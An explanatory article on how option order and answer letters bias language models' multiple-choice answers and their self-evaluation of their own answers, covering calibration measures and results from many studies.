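# Position bias in language models' evaluation of their own answers

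## What are self-evaluation, calibration and position bias?

Position bias is a language model's tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in a list. Self-evaluation is the practice of asking a language model to judge its own answers. Position bias can affect self-evaluation because the model is often asked to choose from several options, and their order can change its choice.

Given any text, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Researchers can therefore see both the answer a model gives and the probability the model assigns to it. Many treat that probability as a measure of confidence. The measure is only useful if it depends on whether the answer is right, but an order effect makes it also depend on the layout of the text.

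### One question, two passes

For example, Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, a small open model, a school science question: "Which type of energy does a radiator give off?" The options were heat (A), light (B), solar (C) and electrical (D). The model answered A, which is correct. They then rotated the options so that each one appeared once at every letter, and the model answered A all four times. Its answer was "heat" in the original order, then "electrical", "solar" and "light" as each of these moved to the top. In the three rotated lists, the option at A got probabilities of 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68, while heat got 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32.

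In the first pass, the model produces an answer, either freely or by picking a listed option. In the second pass, the same model judges one or more of the answers it produced. A candidate answer is an answer the model is given to judge or choose.

Suppose the model has just picked "electrical" from a rotated list. A common form of second pass comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study of Anthropic's early models. The new prompt repeats the question, gives "electrical" as the proposed answer, and asks whether that answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". The probability the model puts on "(A)" is P(True), its estimate that the proposed answer is correct. A P(True) of 0.2 would flag the mistake, while 0.9 would mean the model was confident in a wrong answer. Kadavath and colleagues found P(True) fairly well calibrated when the prompt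 included worked examples and poorly calibrated without them. Researchers still use the method, and *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) applies it across several languages.

The true/false prompt lists "True" first, as option A, so a model that leans towards A will lean towards approving the answer. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) tested models that read both images and text on 1,218 true/false statements about spatial relations, once with "true" at A and once with "false" at A. LLaVA-NeXT-7B chose A for 79% of the statements in one order and 85% in the other, so most of its verdicts reversed when the options swapped. LLaVA-1.5-7B instead favoured the word "true", choosing it 74% and 98.5% of the time in the two orders. Testing only one order would not have distinguished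 a preference for A from a preference for "true". The statements came from a benchmark and were not the models' own answers, but the format is close to that of P(True).

### Place, letter and order

Ordinary multiple-choice questions have the same ambiguity. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) separated two possible causes of a lopsided choice. These are position bias, a preference for a place such as first or last, and label bias, a preference for a letter such as "A", which they call token bias. The first option in a normal list is always A, so reordering the option texts under fixed letters cannot distinguish the two. An experimenter has to assign the letters in an unusual order or remove them. The radiator question shows a clear order effect, meaning a change caused only by reordering the candidates, but does not establish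 what causes that effect.

Researchers also measure the size of an order effect in more than one way. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) move the correct option through every position and take the gap between the best and worst accuracy. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gap was 57 percentage points for a very small model and about 2 for GPT-5.2. This measure needs an answer key, and it averages over questions. If a new order turns one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right, accuracy stays the same although both answers changed. Ok and colleagues count such changes question by question and call the result the flip rate.

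Second passes also differ in how many candidates the model sees. In a pointwise judgement, the model evaluates one candidate at a time, as with P(True). In a joint judgement, it sees two or more together and chooses among them or scores them.

Pointwise judgement has no candidate order because the model sees one candidate at a time, but it has drawbacks. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) had models score each option alone from 0 to 100 and took the highest-scoring one as the answer. Two small models gave so many equal scores that on about a fifth of the questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, tie-breaking determined whether the answer was right. The method also scored 12 to 23 points below ordinary multiple choice on questions with an option such as "all of the above", which makes no sense by itself.

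Judging candidate answers together lets the model compare them, but each candidate's score then depends on the others. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lists three problems with this approach. A candidate's score can change with its position. Two correct candidates split the probability between them, so each looks less likely to be correct. If every candidate is wrong, the model still has to pick one, which can make a bad answer look strong.

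### What self-evaluation is for

A system can use confidence scores to abstain, replying "I don't know" in place of its lowest-scoring answers. Ren and colleagues call this selective generation. It requires scores that are comparable across questions, and a joint score may not be, for the reasons just given.

Self-evaluation can also be used to select among samples. A model that answers the same question several times, with some randomness, will often produce the right answer at least once. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about long videos, drew eight answers per question from one model. On its main benchmark, the eight included a correct answer 78.8% of the time, but a majority vote was right only 58.9% of the time. A good judge of those samples could in principle recover the difference, about twenty points. For this use, scores only have to be comparable between answers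 to the same question.

The third use is to report the number itself to a person or another program. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnostic system that hands control to a doctor when its confidence is low. This use requires the reported confidence to match how often the system is correct.

### Measuring confidence

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. In Guo and colleagues' example, 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

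For example, a scoring method X might rate ten answers, six right and four wrong. It gives confidence 0.9 to five of them, of which four are right, and 0.6 to the other five, of which two are right. The answers rated 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.8, and those rated 0.6 have an accuracy of 0.4, so X is overconfident in both groups.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each group by its size:

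ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For X this is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. Zero is perfect.

The Brier score is calculated without grouping the answers. It is the average squared difference between each confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The five answers at 0.9 contribute 4 × 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.85, and the five at 0.6 contribute 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6² = 1.40. The total is 2.25, so the average over ten answers is 0.225. Lower scores are better, and a method that always gave a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25.

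AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) interpreted AUROC this way for radiology, where the pair is a diseased and a healthy patient. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Under X, the right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, the same score in 10 and the lower score in 2. AUROC is therefore (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

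Two other methods, Y and Z, score the same ten answers. Y gives 0.95 to every right answer and 0.85 to every wrong one. Z gives 0.6 to all ten.

| Method | Six right answers | Four wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | four at 0.9, two at 0.6 | one at 0.9, three at 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Y | all at 0.95 | all at 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.291 | 1.00 |
| Z | all at 0.6 | all at 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

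Y ranks the answers perfectly but is badly calibrated, since every answer it scores at 0.85 is wrong. It is still ideal for abstention, because a cut-off at 0.9 removes every error. Z is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) names this case as a key limitation of ECE. Y is also easier to fix than Z. A set of marked answers could be used to learn a correction that turns Y's 0.85 into something near zero, but no rescaling of Z will separate answers that all have the same score.

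ECE also depends on how the researcher groups the answers. Guo and colleagues divide the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, whereas Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of answers. With only ten answers, the second method would put one in each group, and X's ECE would rise from 0.15 to 0.39 because each group's accuracy would be either 0 or 1. The choice matters much less with thousands of answers. Studies also differ in which confidences they count. Kadavath and colleagues use only the most likely option when they compute ECE on multiple-choice questions, while Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, count the confidence given to all four options. These differences make ECEs from different papers hard to compare.

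### Three meanings of "inherit"

The claim that a second pass inherits the position bias of the first could mean any of three things.

It could mean that the second pass has the same kind of weakness, so that its judgement also changes when its options are reordered. This would hold even if the model leaned towards the first option when answering and towards the last when judging. A researcher can test the claim by reordering the second-pass options and changing nothing else.

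It could mean that both passes have the same preference, in direction and in size. Checking this requires comparing the two passes, because a single bias score is not enough. Ok and colleagues prove that, when every option appears equally often in every position, a standard measure of uneven letter choice equals the flip rate multiplied by how lopsided the answers that flip are. Many flips with a mild lean toward A can give the same score as a few flips with a strong lean, so two passes could have the same score and still be biased in different ways.

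It could also mean endorsement, where the second pass approves a choice that order produced in the first. For example, the model might pick "electrical" because it is option A, then give "electrical" a P(True) of 0.9. This can happen without any order effect in the second pass. A judge that approves nearly everything would produce the same result, and swapping "True" and "False" would not expose the problem. Reordering the first-pass list and asking about each answer the model then gives could expose it. If the judge gives 0.9 to both "heat" and "electrical", its scores are inconsistent, since the question has only one correct option.

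*Selecting or Solving?* uses the word to mean something close to endorsement. On its main benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol judged samples from a different model and picked A 1.20 points less often than A was correct. But it picked A 0.26 points more often than A appeared among those samples, so the shortfall came from the candidates rather than the judge.

### Three settings

Which of these meanings can apply depends on what the model saw in each pass.

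In the radiator example, the model chooses from listed options and then judges whether its answer is true or false. The order of the options can affect its first answer, and it can then endorse that answer in the check. Its preferences in the two prompts are hard to compare because choosing A means "electrical" in the first and "True" in the second. Some experiments of this type also have the model judge answers it never picked. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ask for P(True) on each of the four options in turn to measure confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones.

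Ren and colleagues had Google's PaLM 2 generate four free-form answers per question, removed duplicates, labelled the rest with letters and asked the model to choose one. The model saw no options when it generated the answers, so any order effect arises when it chooses. It may still favour the same letters as in ordinary multiple-choice tests, but that preference would not be carried over from its first answers. Kadavath and colleagues tried a variant in which the model sees five of its own samples and then judges one of them true or false. Although the verdict concerns a single answer, the model still sees the samples in a particular order.

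In *Selecting or Solving?* the model answers a multiple-choice question several times, and the judge then chooses among the sampled answers, which keep their original letters. A bias toward A can therefore affect both which answers are sampled and which one the judge chooses. All three meanings can apply at once, and counting the final A's can't separate them. For this reason, the study also had its judges answer the questions without seeing the sampled answers. GPT-5.6 Sol then chose A 1.74 points more often than A was correct, a small bias toward A, whereas its selections had seemed to show a bias away from A.

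## How do option order and labels change a model's first answer?

Some of the largest reported order effects come from 2023 studies of models that are now obsolete. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported in Megagon Labs' *Order Matters* that reordering the options made performance vary by up to 75% across benchmarks. They and others attributed such effects mainly to position bias, but an experiment from the same year suggested that the letters labeling the options were the main cause.

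### Separating labels from positions

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and 19 open models from the LLaMA, Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon families. In one test they put the correct answer at the same letter in every MMLU question. LLaMA-30B scored 68.2% when the answer was always at A and 41.2% when it was always at D. Falcon-40B-Instruct scored higher at D (69.1%) than at A (38.3%). GPT-3.5-turbo did best at C (74.2%) and worst at D (60.9%).

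Each model tended to favour the same option letter across different subjects, but models of different sizes within one family, trained on the same data, did not all favour the same one. This is evidence against the explanation that models prefer certain letters because those letters are correct more often in the training data.

To separate label bias from position bias, Zheng and colleagues changed the prompt in two ways.

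The first change shuffled the letters. The radiator question might then read "C. heat, A. light, D. solar, B. electrical". A model that prefers the letter A would lean towards "light", and one that prefers the top of the list would lean towards "heat". Over many shuffled lists, each letter appears in every position, so a preference for one position no longer favours any one letter.

The second change removed the letters and had the model select the option itself instead of a letter. Any remaining bias must come from position.

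To measure how strongly a model favors some option letters over others, the paper calculates the model's recall for each letter. Recall for A, for example, is the share of questions with correct answer A that the model gets right. The paper then takes the standard deviation of the recalls. Recalls of 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% give a standard deviation of 11.2 percentage points, and equal recalls give zero.

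For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the figure was 5.5 with the normal list, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it was 3.3, 3.7 and 0.6. The imbalance between letters remained when the letters were shuffled and mostly disappeared without them, so Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias was the stronger cause. Replacing the letters with the numbers 1 to 4 reduced the MMLU figure only to 3.8, and putting the letters in brackets raised it to 8.1. Zheng and colleagues used their finding about label bias to build a correction called PriDe, which estimates a model's letter preference from a few questions and removes it from the rest.

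The evidence that option letters cause the bias is strong for GPT-3.5-turbo and weaker for some of the other models. LLaMA-30B, Vicuna-33B and Falcon-40B still strongly favored certain positions without letters. Removing the letters lowered Falcon-7B-Instruct's bias score from 28.7 to 13.7, according to a review of the dispute by Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, but that is still more than twice GPT-3.5-turbo's score with letters. For Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, the score rose slightly on two of the three benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that in these models the letter bias and the position bias had partly cancelled each other out.

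Removing the letters also changed the task. GPT-3.5-turbo had to write out its chosen option in full. For the open models, the researchers calculated the probability of each option's text, adjusted for length, and took the option with the highest result as the answer. Some of the fall in bias could come from this change in how answers were read. Removing the letters also made most models less accurate.

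More recent work suggests that the cause varies by model. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) tested models on a synthetic benchmark called NonsenseQA. They found that some models relied on an option's position, some on its label, some on the pattern of correct answers in the worked examples, and some on a mixture of these cues.

Most experiments since 2023 keep the option letters in alphabetical order, so they can't separate the effect of an option's label from the effect of its position, even when the result is reported as position bias. This limitation applies to the measurements in the rest of this section.

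### How large is the effect in current models?

Li and colleagues repeated the answer-moving test on eight recent models with about 14,000 MMLU questions. They switched off the models' thinking modes, in which they write a long chain of reasoning before answering. They tried four prompts: a direct request for the letter, the same request after five solved examples, an instruction to "think step by step", and five examples that included reasoning.

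The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst position.

| Model | Direct | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Five examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
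| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

GPT-5.2's result can be roughly compared with those of Zheng and colleagues in 2023, who also moved the correct answer through all four letters on MMLU without examples in the prompt. Their figures give a gap of 13.3 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 27.0 for LLaMA-30B. GPT-5.2's gap of 3.6 points is about a quarter of GPT-3.5-turbo's.

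The smallest model had the most position bias, with an average gap of 20.7 points over the four prompts. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less bias, but the trend is weak among the other seven, whose average gaps range from 3.8 to 8.2 points. Qwen3-32B had the lowest average, below GPT-5.2 at 4.4. With the direct prompt, Qwen3-235B had nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B.

The prompt often matters as much as the model. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's gap from 1.6 to 10.1 and Qwen3-30B's from 8.6 to 19.8. If the correct answers in the examples are unevenly spread across the letters, the model may pick up a preference from them. Zheng and colleagues had seen something similar in LLaMA-30B, which avoided C without examples and favoured it with five.

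Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap in six of the eight models. It left GPT-5.2's gap unchanged and doubled DeepSeek-V3.2's small one. The prompt with examples that included reasoning gave five models their smallest English gap but gave GPT-5.2 its largest.

Accuracy was usually highest when the correct answer came first. This fits an earlier finding, cited by Didenko and colleagues, that 43 models favoured "A" even when the options were in random order.

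A model's gap in English does not reliably predict its gap in other languages. Li and colleagues ran the step-by-step prompt on questions translated into Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English, 4.1 in Spanish, 6.0 in Arabic and Japanese, and 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B had gaps of 2.6 in Chinese and 29.5 in Arabic, and Qwen3-30B's gap reached 27.5 in Japanese. Only DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 points in every language. With 1,425 questions per language, chance could explain a gap of a point or two but not one of 20.

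### How many individual answers change?

Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, counted how often reordering the options changed the answers of two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. They showed each of 1,200 questions with its options in eight orders and took the letter with the highest probability as the answer. They used no random sampling, so only the order could change the result.

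The smaller model changed its answer at least once on 77% of the questions, and the larger model on 55%. When Khan and colleagues compared one option order with another, the smaller model chose a different option 42% of the time and the larger model 28%, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing.

They also measured how far each model's choices departed from an even split between the four letters, and got 0.15 and 0.07 on a scale where 0 is perfectly even. In 2023, on a balanced sample of MMLU questions, GPT-3.5-turbo chose A, B, C and D 22.5%, 25.6%, 32.3% and 19.6% of the time, or 0.08 on the same scale. Qwen3-1.7B's overall preference, at 0.07, is about as mild, yet reordering the options changes its answer to more than half of the questions. Those changes must mostly go in different directions on different questions.

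Compressing a model can make the preference much stronger. People who run models on their own computers often store the weights with fewer bits to save memory. One of Khan and colleagues' questions asks which items would be most useful at home during a power failure, and the right answer is flashlights and extra batteries. The uncompressed Qwen3-0.6B chose it in all four rotations of the list. With 4-bit weights, the same model chose A in all four, whatever A was. They picked this question to illustrate the mechanism, but the overall results changed in the same direction. The model's departure from an even split rose from 0.15 to 0.53, and its accuracy fell from 49% to 35%. The larger model's departure from an even split rose only from 0.07 to 0.12.

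Damage to the weights can create a letter preference without any rounding, so the rounding itself may not be what matters. Adding random noise of the same size as the rounding error to the smaller model's weights gave 0.15 in one attempt and 0.37 in another, which shows that the amount varies from one damaged copy to the next.

### The bias grows with uncertainty

Option order has little effect when a model knows the answer. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino tested this in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (2025) by making the same questions progressively harder to decide. They took 7,609 questions in Italian, each with a passage containing the answer, and had Gemini 2 write a plausible wrong answer to each. Five models then chose between the two answers, once in each order.

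In the easiest condition, the model saw the passage. In the second, it had to choose an answer without the passage. In the third, both answers were wrong and unrelated to the question, so the model had no good reason to choose either.

The table shows how often each model chose the correct answer when that answer came first and when it came second. In the last column, neither answer is correct, so the figures show how often each model chose the one the researchers designated.

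| Model | Passage shown (first / second) | No passage (first / second) | Two unrelated answers (first / second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% / 84.6% | 66.2% / 28.8% | 64.8% / 10.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 91.8% / 90.7% | 69.5% / 66.2% | 41.1% / 59.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93.0% / 90.9% | 76.5% / 61.2% | 61.6% / 26.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 93.0% / 91.3% | 69.3% / 76.2% | 25.6% / 52.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92.3% / 91.2% | 63.7% / 76.1% | 70.5% / 28.8% |

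With the passage, option order made a difference of about 1 or 2 points for every model except Llama, for which the difference was 9 points. Averaged over the five models, the difference was 3 points with the passage, 15 without it and 35 with two unrelated answers.

Labruna and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but three conditions are too few to establish that. The conditions also differ in more than uncertainty. When the passage was missing, the instructions were to pick the more plausible answer even if neither seemed correct. Llama often failed to reply with A or B. In the second condition, this happened 507 times when the correct answer came first and 2,026 times when it came second, so some of Llama's 37-point difference may come from those failures. But the other four models also showed much larger differences in the third condition than in the first, so the general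 pattern doesn't depend on Llama.

Greater uncertainty affected the models differently. With two unrelated answers, Llama, Gemini 1.5 and Phi-4 favoured the first, while the other two models favoured the second. Phi-4 had leaned towards the second in the previous condition.

The direction of the bias also depends on the kind of question. Labruna and colleagues gave the same models 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds, and asked which reply was more persuasive. All five models favoured the second reply. Gemma chose the more persuasive reply 82.3% of the time when it came second and 30.2% when it came first. Four of the five models favoured the first option when the pairs were long answers to factual questions.

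A fixed preference for the letter A or B could not produce both results in the same model. Labruna and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models may have learned from online discussions that stronger arguments tend to come later, as replies to weaker ones. Labels alone cannot easily explain a preference that changes with the type of text, which limits how far the 2023 conclusion about labels applies outside exam questions.

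### Why high accuracy can hide the bias

If order mainly affects questions the model can't answer reliably, a test on easy questions will show little bias in any model. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly in any order and picks A on the other 40%. It scores 100% when the correct answer is always at A and 60% when it is always elsewhere, a gap of 40 points. A second model that answers 98% correctly in any order and picks A on the rest has a gap of only 2 points, although its bias on those questions is just as strong.

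In general, under this simple assumption:

gap = share of unsettled questions × difference between the most and least favoured letters on those questions

If GPT-5.2 were unsure about a tenth of the MMLU questions, and its 3.6-point gap between its most and least favoured letters came entirely from those questions, the gap on them would be 36 points.

*Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) tested four commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) on questions from five MMLU subjects, with the options in every possible order. A statistical test for uneven choices detected position bias only where the model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Tamba places every frontier model above that range on standard MMLU, and argues that a negative result there means "not measurable, not unbiased".

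The exact limits probably reflect the size and design of the test. Tamba made 24,000 calls, or about 50 questions per subject for each model if they were evenly divided. A model with 96% accuracy would get only two of the 50 wrong. Li and colleagues used about 14,000 questions and could measure gaps of a few points in the strongest models. The lower limit doesn't apply to every model either, since LLaMA-30B had a 27-point gap in 2023 with an ordinary accuracy of 53%. Tamba's warning still applies to any small test that finds no bias in a model with near-perfect scores.

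### Does reasoning remove it?

Li and colleagues describe thinking models as "nearly immune" to position bias. They tested two, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, on multiple-choice questions. Turning on the thinking mode made DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy more even across the four positions. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy was already nearly even with the step-by-step prompt, so thinking could add little, and its accuracy went down. The claim therefore depends heavily on one model's improvement. They did not test GPT-5.2's thinking mode in Chinese, where its gap without thinking was largest.

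Other evidence for the claim comes from law school admission questions, which have five options. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models and found that shuffling the options did not meaningfully affect performance. Five of the models scored between 97% and 99% on the larger set of 1,037 questions. GPT-5, the best of them, got only about 12 wrong, so there were few errors that option order could have caused.

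Two small models in the same experiment scored 57% and 63%, so a ceiling effect can't explain their results. But overall accuracy is a weak measure of bias when the correct answers are spread across all the letters. A model that favours A gains on questions where A is correct and loses on the others, both before and after a shuffle. Moving every correct answer to the same letter, as Zheng and Li did, is a more sensitive test.

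Reasoning can also make the bias worse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on economic choices, with and without an instruction to explain their reasoning first. It estimated a position term for each model, where zero means no preference and the sign gives the direction. With reasoning, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2. Qwen 3's preference reversed and became stronger, going from 0.31 to −1.14. One explanation in the paper is that the written reasoning justifies a choice that position had already determined.

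These results can be compatible. Exam questions have correct answers that a model can find by reasoning, and option order can't influence the questions it settles this way. In the example above, if thinking cut GPT-5.2's unsettled questions from 10% to 2%, its gap would fall from 3.6 points to 0.7, even if order still affected the remaining unsettled questions just as strongly. A choice that depends on attitudes to risk has no correct answer, so option order may influence the model as much after reasoning as before.

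The type of question is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) studied AI agents that shop for a user, which also involves weighing preferences. They found that position affected the final choice mainly when the agents used less reasoning effort. The models may differ too, since the economic experiment prompted small models to explain themselves, while thinking models are specially trained to reason at length. None of these experiments varied the type of question and the type of reasoning separately.

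The length of the reasoning is even harder to interpret. A model might drift towards a favoured position as it writes more, or it might write more because the question is difficult. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) supports the second possibility. It compared models' immediate answers with those they reached by reasoning, and found that they reasoned longer when the two conflicted more. On a character-counting task in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 736 tokens on the half of the questions with more conflict and 557 on the other half. The increase was 21% for QwQ-32B and 30% for a smaller model.

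Labruna and colleagues' results would predict the strongest order effects on the questions a model is least sure about. If those are also the questions with more conflict, longer reasoning and stronger position bias could occur together without one causing the other. To test for a causal link, an experimenter would have to vary the amount of reasoning on the same questions and reorder the options at each length.

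## How well does a model judge one answer at a time, and does presentation matter?

P(True) is a pointwise judgement, so it avoids the problems that Ren and colleagues listed for joint judgement. But the model still has to choose between "True" and "False", and the prompt still has to present the answer in some way.

### From multiple choice to P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues arrived at P(True) through ordinary multiple-choice tests. They used four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, which Anthropic had trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The largest models were well calibrated when questions listed lettered options and the model only had to produce a letter. This held on MMLU, BIG-Bench (a large collection of varied tasks) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

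Calibration was worse when the models had to write out the chosen option in full instead of giving its letter. In free text, a correct answer's probability is spread over many wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so any one wording can have a low probability even when the answer's total probability is high. This doesn't happen with a letter, which is a single token and has no paraphrases.

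"Is this answer correct?" can be posed as a multiple-choice question with two options. If models are calibrated on multiple-choice questions, the probability they give to "True" should also be calibrated, so it could be used to measure their confidence in any answer.

One gap in this argument is that multiple choice only requires comparing options. A model may give an option 0.9 because the others are absurd, without strong evidence that it is correct. To test whether the models could judge options independently, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and neither five nor 20 worked examples solved the problem.

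The models' difficulty was mainly with "none of the above" itself, rather than with its fixed place as the last option, D. Kadavath and colleagues also measured calibration for option D alone, with and without the replacement, and it was much better when D was an ordinary answer.

The true/false format worked better. Kadavath and colleagues took the correct answer and one random wrong answer from each multiple-choice question and asked about each separately. With the radiator question, their prompt would look like this:

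```
Question: Which type of energy does a radiator give off?
Proposed Answer: electrical
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

On BIG-Bench questions in this form, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

That result also limits how strongly this model could have leaned towards "(A)". Half of the proposed answers were correct, so a calibrated judge's P(True) must average 0.5. A strong general preference for "(A)" would have raised that average and made the model poorly calibrated. But people wrote these answers, so the result doesn't show whether the same limit holds when the model judges its own.

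### Judging the model's own answers

In the self-evaluation tests, the models first answered questions freely, with random sampling, and then judged those answers with the true/false prompt. The main tasks were trivia, arithmetic, filling in a missing word in a passage, mathematical word problems (GSM8K) and short programming problems (HumanEval).

The largest model's P(True) scores noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones on these tasks, but their calibration depended on the examples in the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues' "zero-shot" prompt still began with six hand-written examples, the same for every task. With this prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated. They were typically close to 0.5, and on arithmetic they were above 0.5 for almost every sample. With 20 examples from the task itself, calibration became reasonably good.

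The extra examples mainly improved calibration and did little for AUROC. The scores already ranked the answers in roughly the right order, and the examples moved the scores to the right level. A preference for "(A)" could have caused the original miscalibration, since it would raise every P(True) without changing the ranking. General overconfidence could have had the same effect, and this experiment doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

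The scores were still useful for filtering. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers overall, and the advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues conclude that as models grow, their ability to check answers improves faster than their ability to produce them.

They expected a model's own answers to be harder to judge than options from a test, because the model's samples may lie close to the boundary between what it considers true and false. Suppose a model asked for the first US president assigns a probability of 0.60 to Washington, 0.35 to Adams and 0.05 to Jackson. A test writer who picks one of the two wrong names at random will choose Adams half the time, but a wrong answer sampled from the model will be Adams seven times out of eight. When the model judges its own answers, it therefore mostly has to reject mistakes it finds plausible.

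In a test of this, models of each size judged samples from models of every other size. Samples from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model was judging. This fits the explanation, but smaller models may also make cruder mistakes that any judge would catch. Larger models were better overall at judging samples, including their own.

None of this requires a model to recognise its own work. Kadavath and colleagues point out that their models usually had no explicit way to know whether they had written a piece of text.

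### Showing five samples

Kadavath and colleagues got better results by showing the model five of its own samples, including the one it had to judge. This helped considerably on the tasks with short answers and less on GSM8K and programming. Showing the samples together with 20 task examples gave the best Brier scores on every task.

They describe the extra samples as brainstorming, which suggests that seeing alternatives helps the model think about the answer. But the model may simply be counting how often the judged answer appears. Counting would be enough to get all six hand-written examples right without knowing any of the facts, because the judged answer appears three times among the five samples in each of the three examples marked true, and once in each of the three marked false.

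Counting would also explain why the samples helped less with long answers, since two programs or two worked solutions are rarely identical. Kadavath and colleagues note a resemblance to self-consistency, which takes a model's most frequent answer, but they did not test how much of the improvement came from counting.

The order of the samples could also affect P(True). In all six hand-written examples, the judged answer comes first in the list. Kadavath and colleagues don't report testing it in other positions, such as third or fifth.

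### Has anyone swapped "True" and "False"?

In the original prompt, "True" is always option A and comes first. The hand-written examples contain three true and three false answers, so they don't teach the model that one letter is more common, but they can't remove a preference it already has. Asking about the same answers again with "(A) False" and "(B) True" would test for such a preference.

No published study appears to have done this for P(True) on a model's own answers. The closest evidence comes from other two-option questions, and it gives good reason to run the test.

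*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) scored yes/no questions about 32 synthetic cases twice, once with "Yes" at A and once with "No" at A. With the plainest prompt, the model picked the same letter both times in 27 of the 32 cases, and so gave opposite verdicts. Across all prompt versions, the number of cases with opposite verdicts ranged from 18 to 28.

The totals also show how much testing only one order can miss. When the two orders disagree, exactly one verdict is right, so the 27 disagreements produced 27 correct verdicts. The plain prompt produced 37 correct verdicts in all, so the other ten must have come from the five remaining cases, where the model was right both times. The model's verdicts were therefore reliable when they stayed the same after the swap, but this happened in only five cases.

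An older study, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), suggests why "(A)" might attract a model. It randomised both the order of survey answers and their letters, and found significant letter and position biases in every model for most questions. It hypothesised that small models favour "A" because the word "A" often begins an English sentence. When the labels included both "A" and "I", another common first word, small models favoured "I". When the letters were closer in frequency, label bias became somewhat less common, but position bias grew. Either bias could favour "True" in the original prompt.

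Many later versions of P(True) drop the letters. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* prompts the model to answer only "True" or "False" and compares the probabilities of the two words. This removes any preference for the letter A, but the model may still favor the word "True", or whichever word the prompt mentions first, which in that study is always "True".

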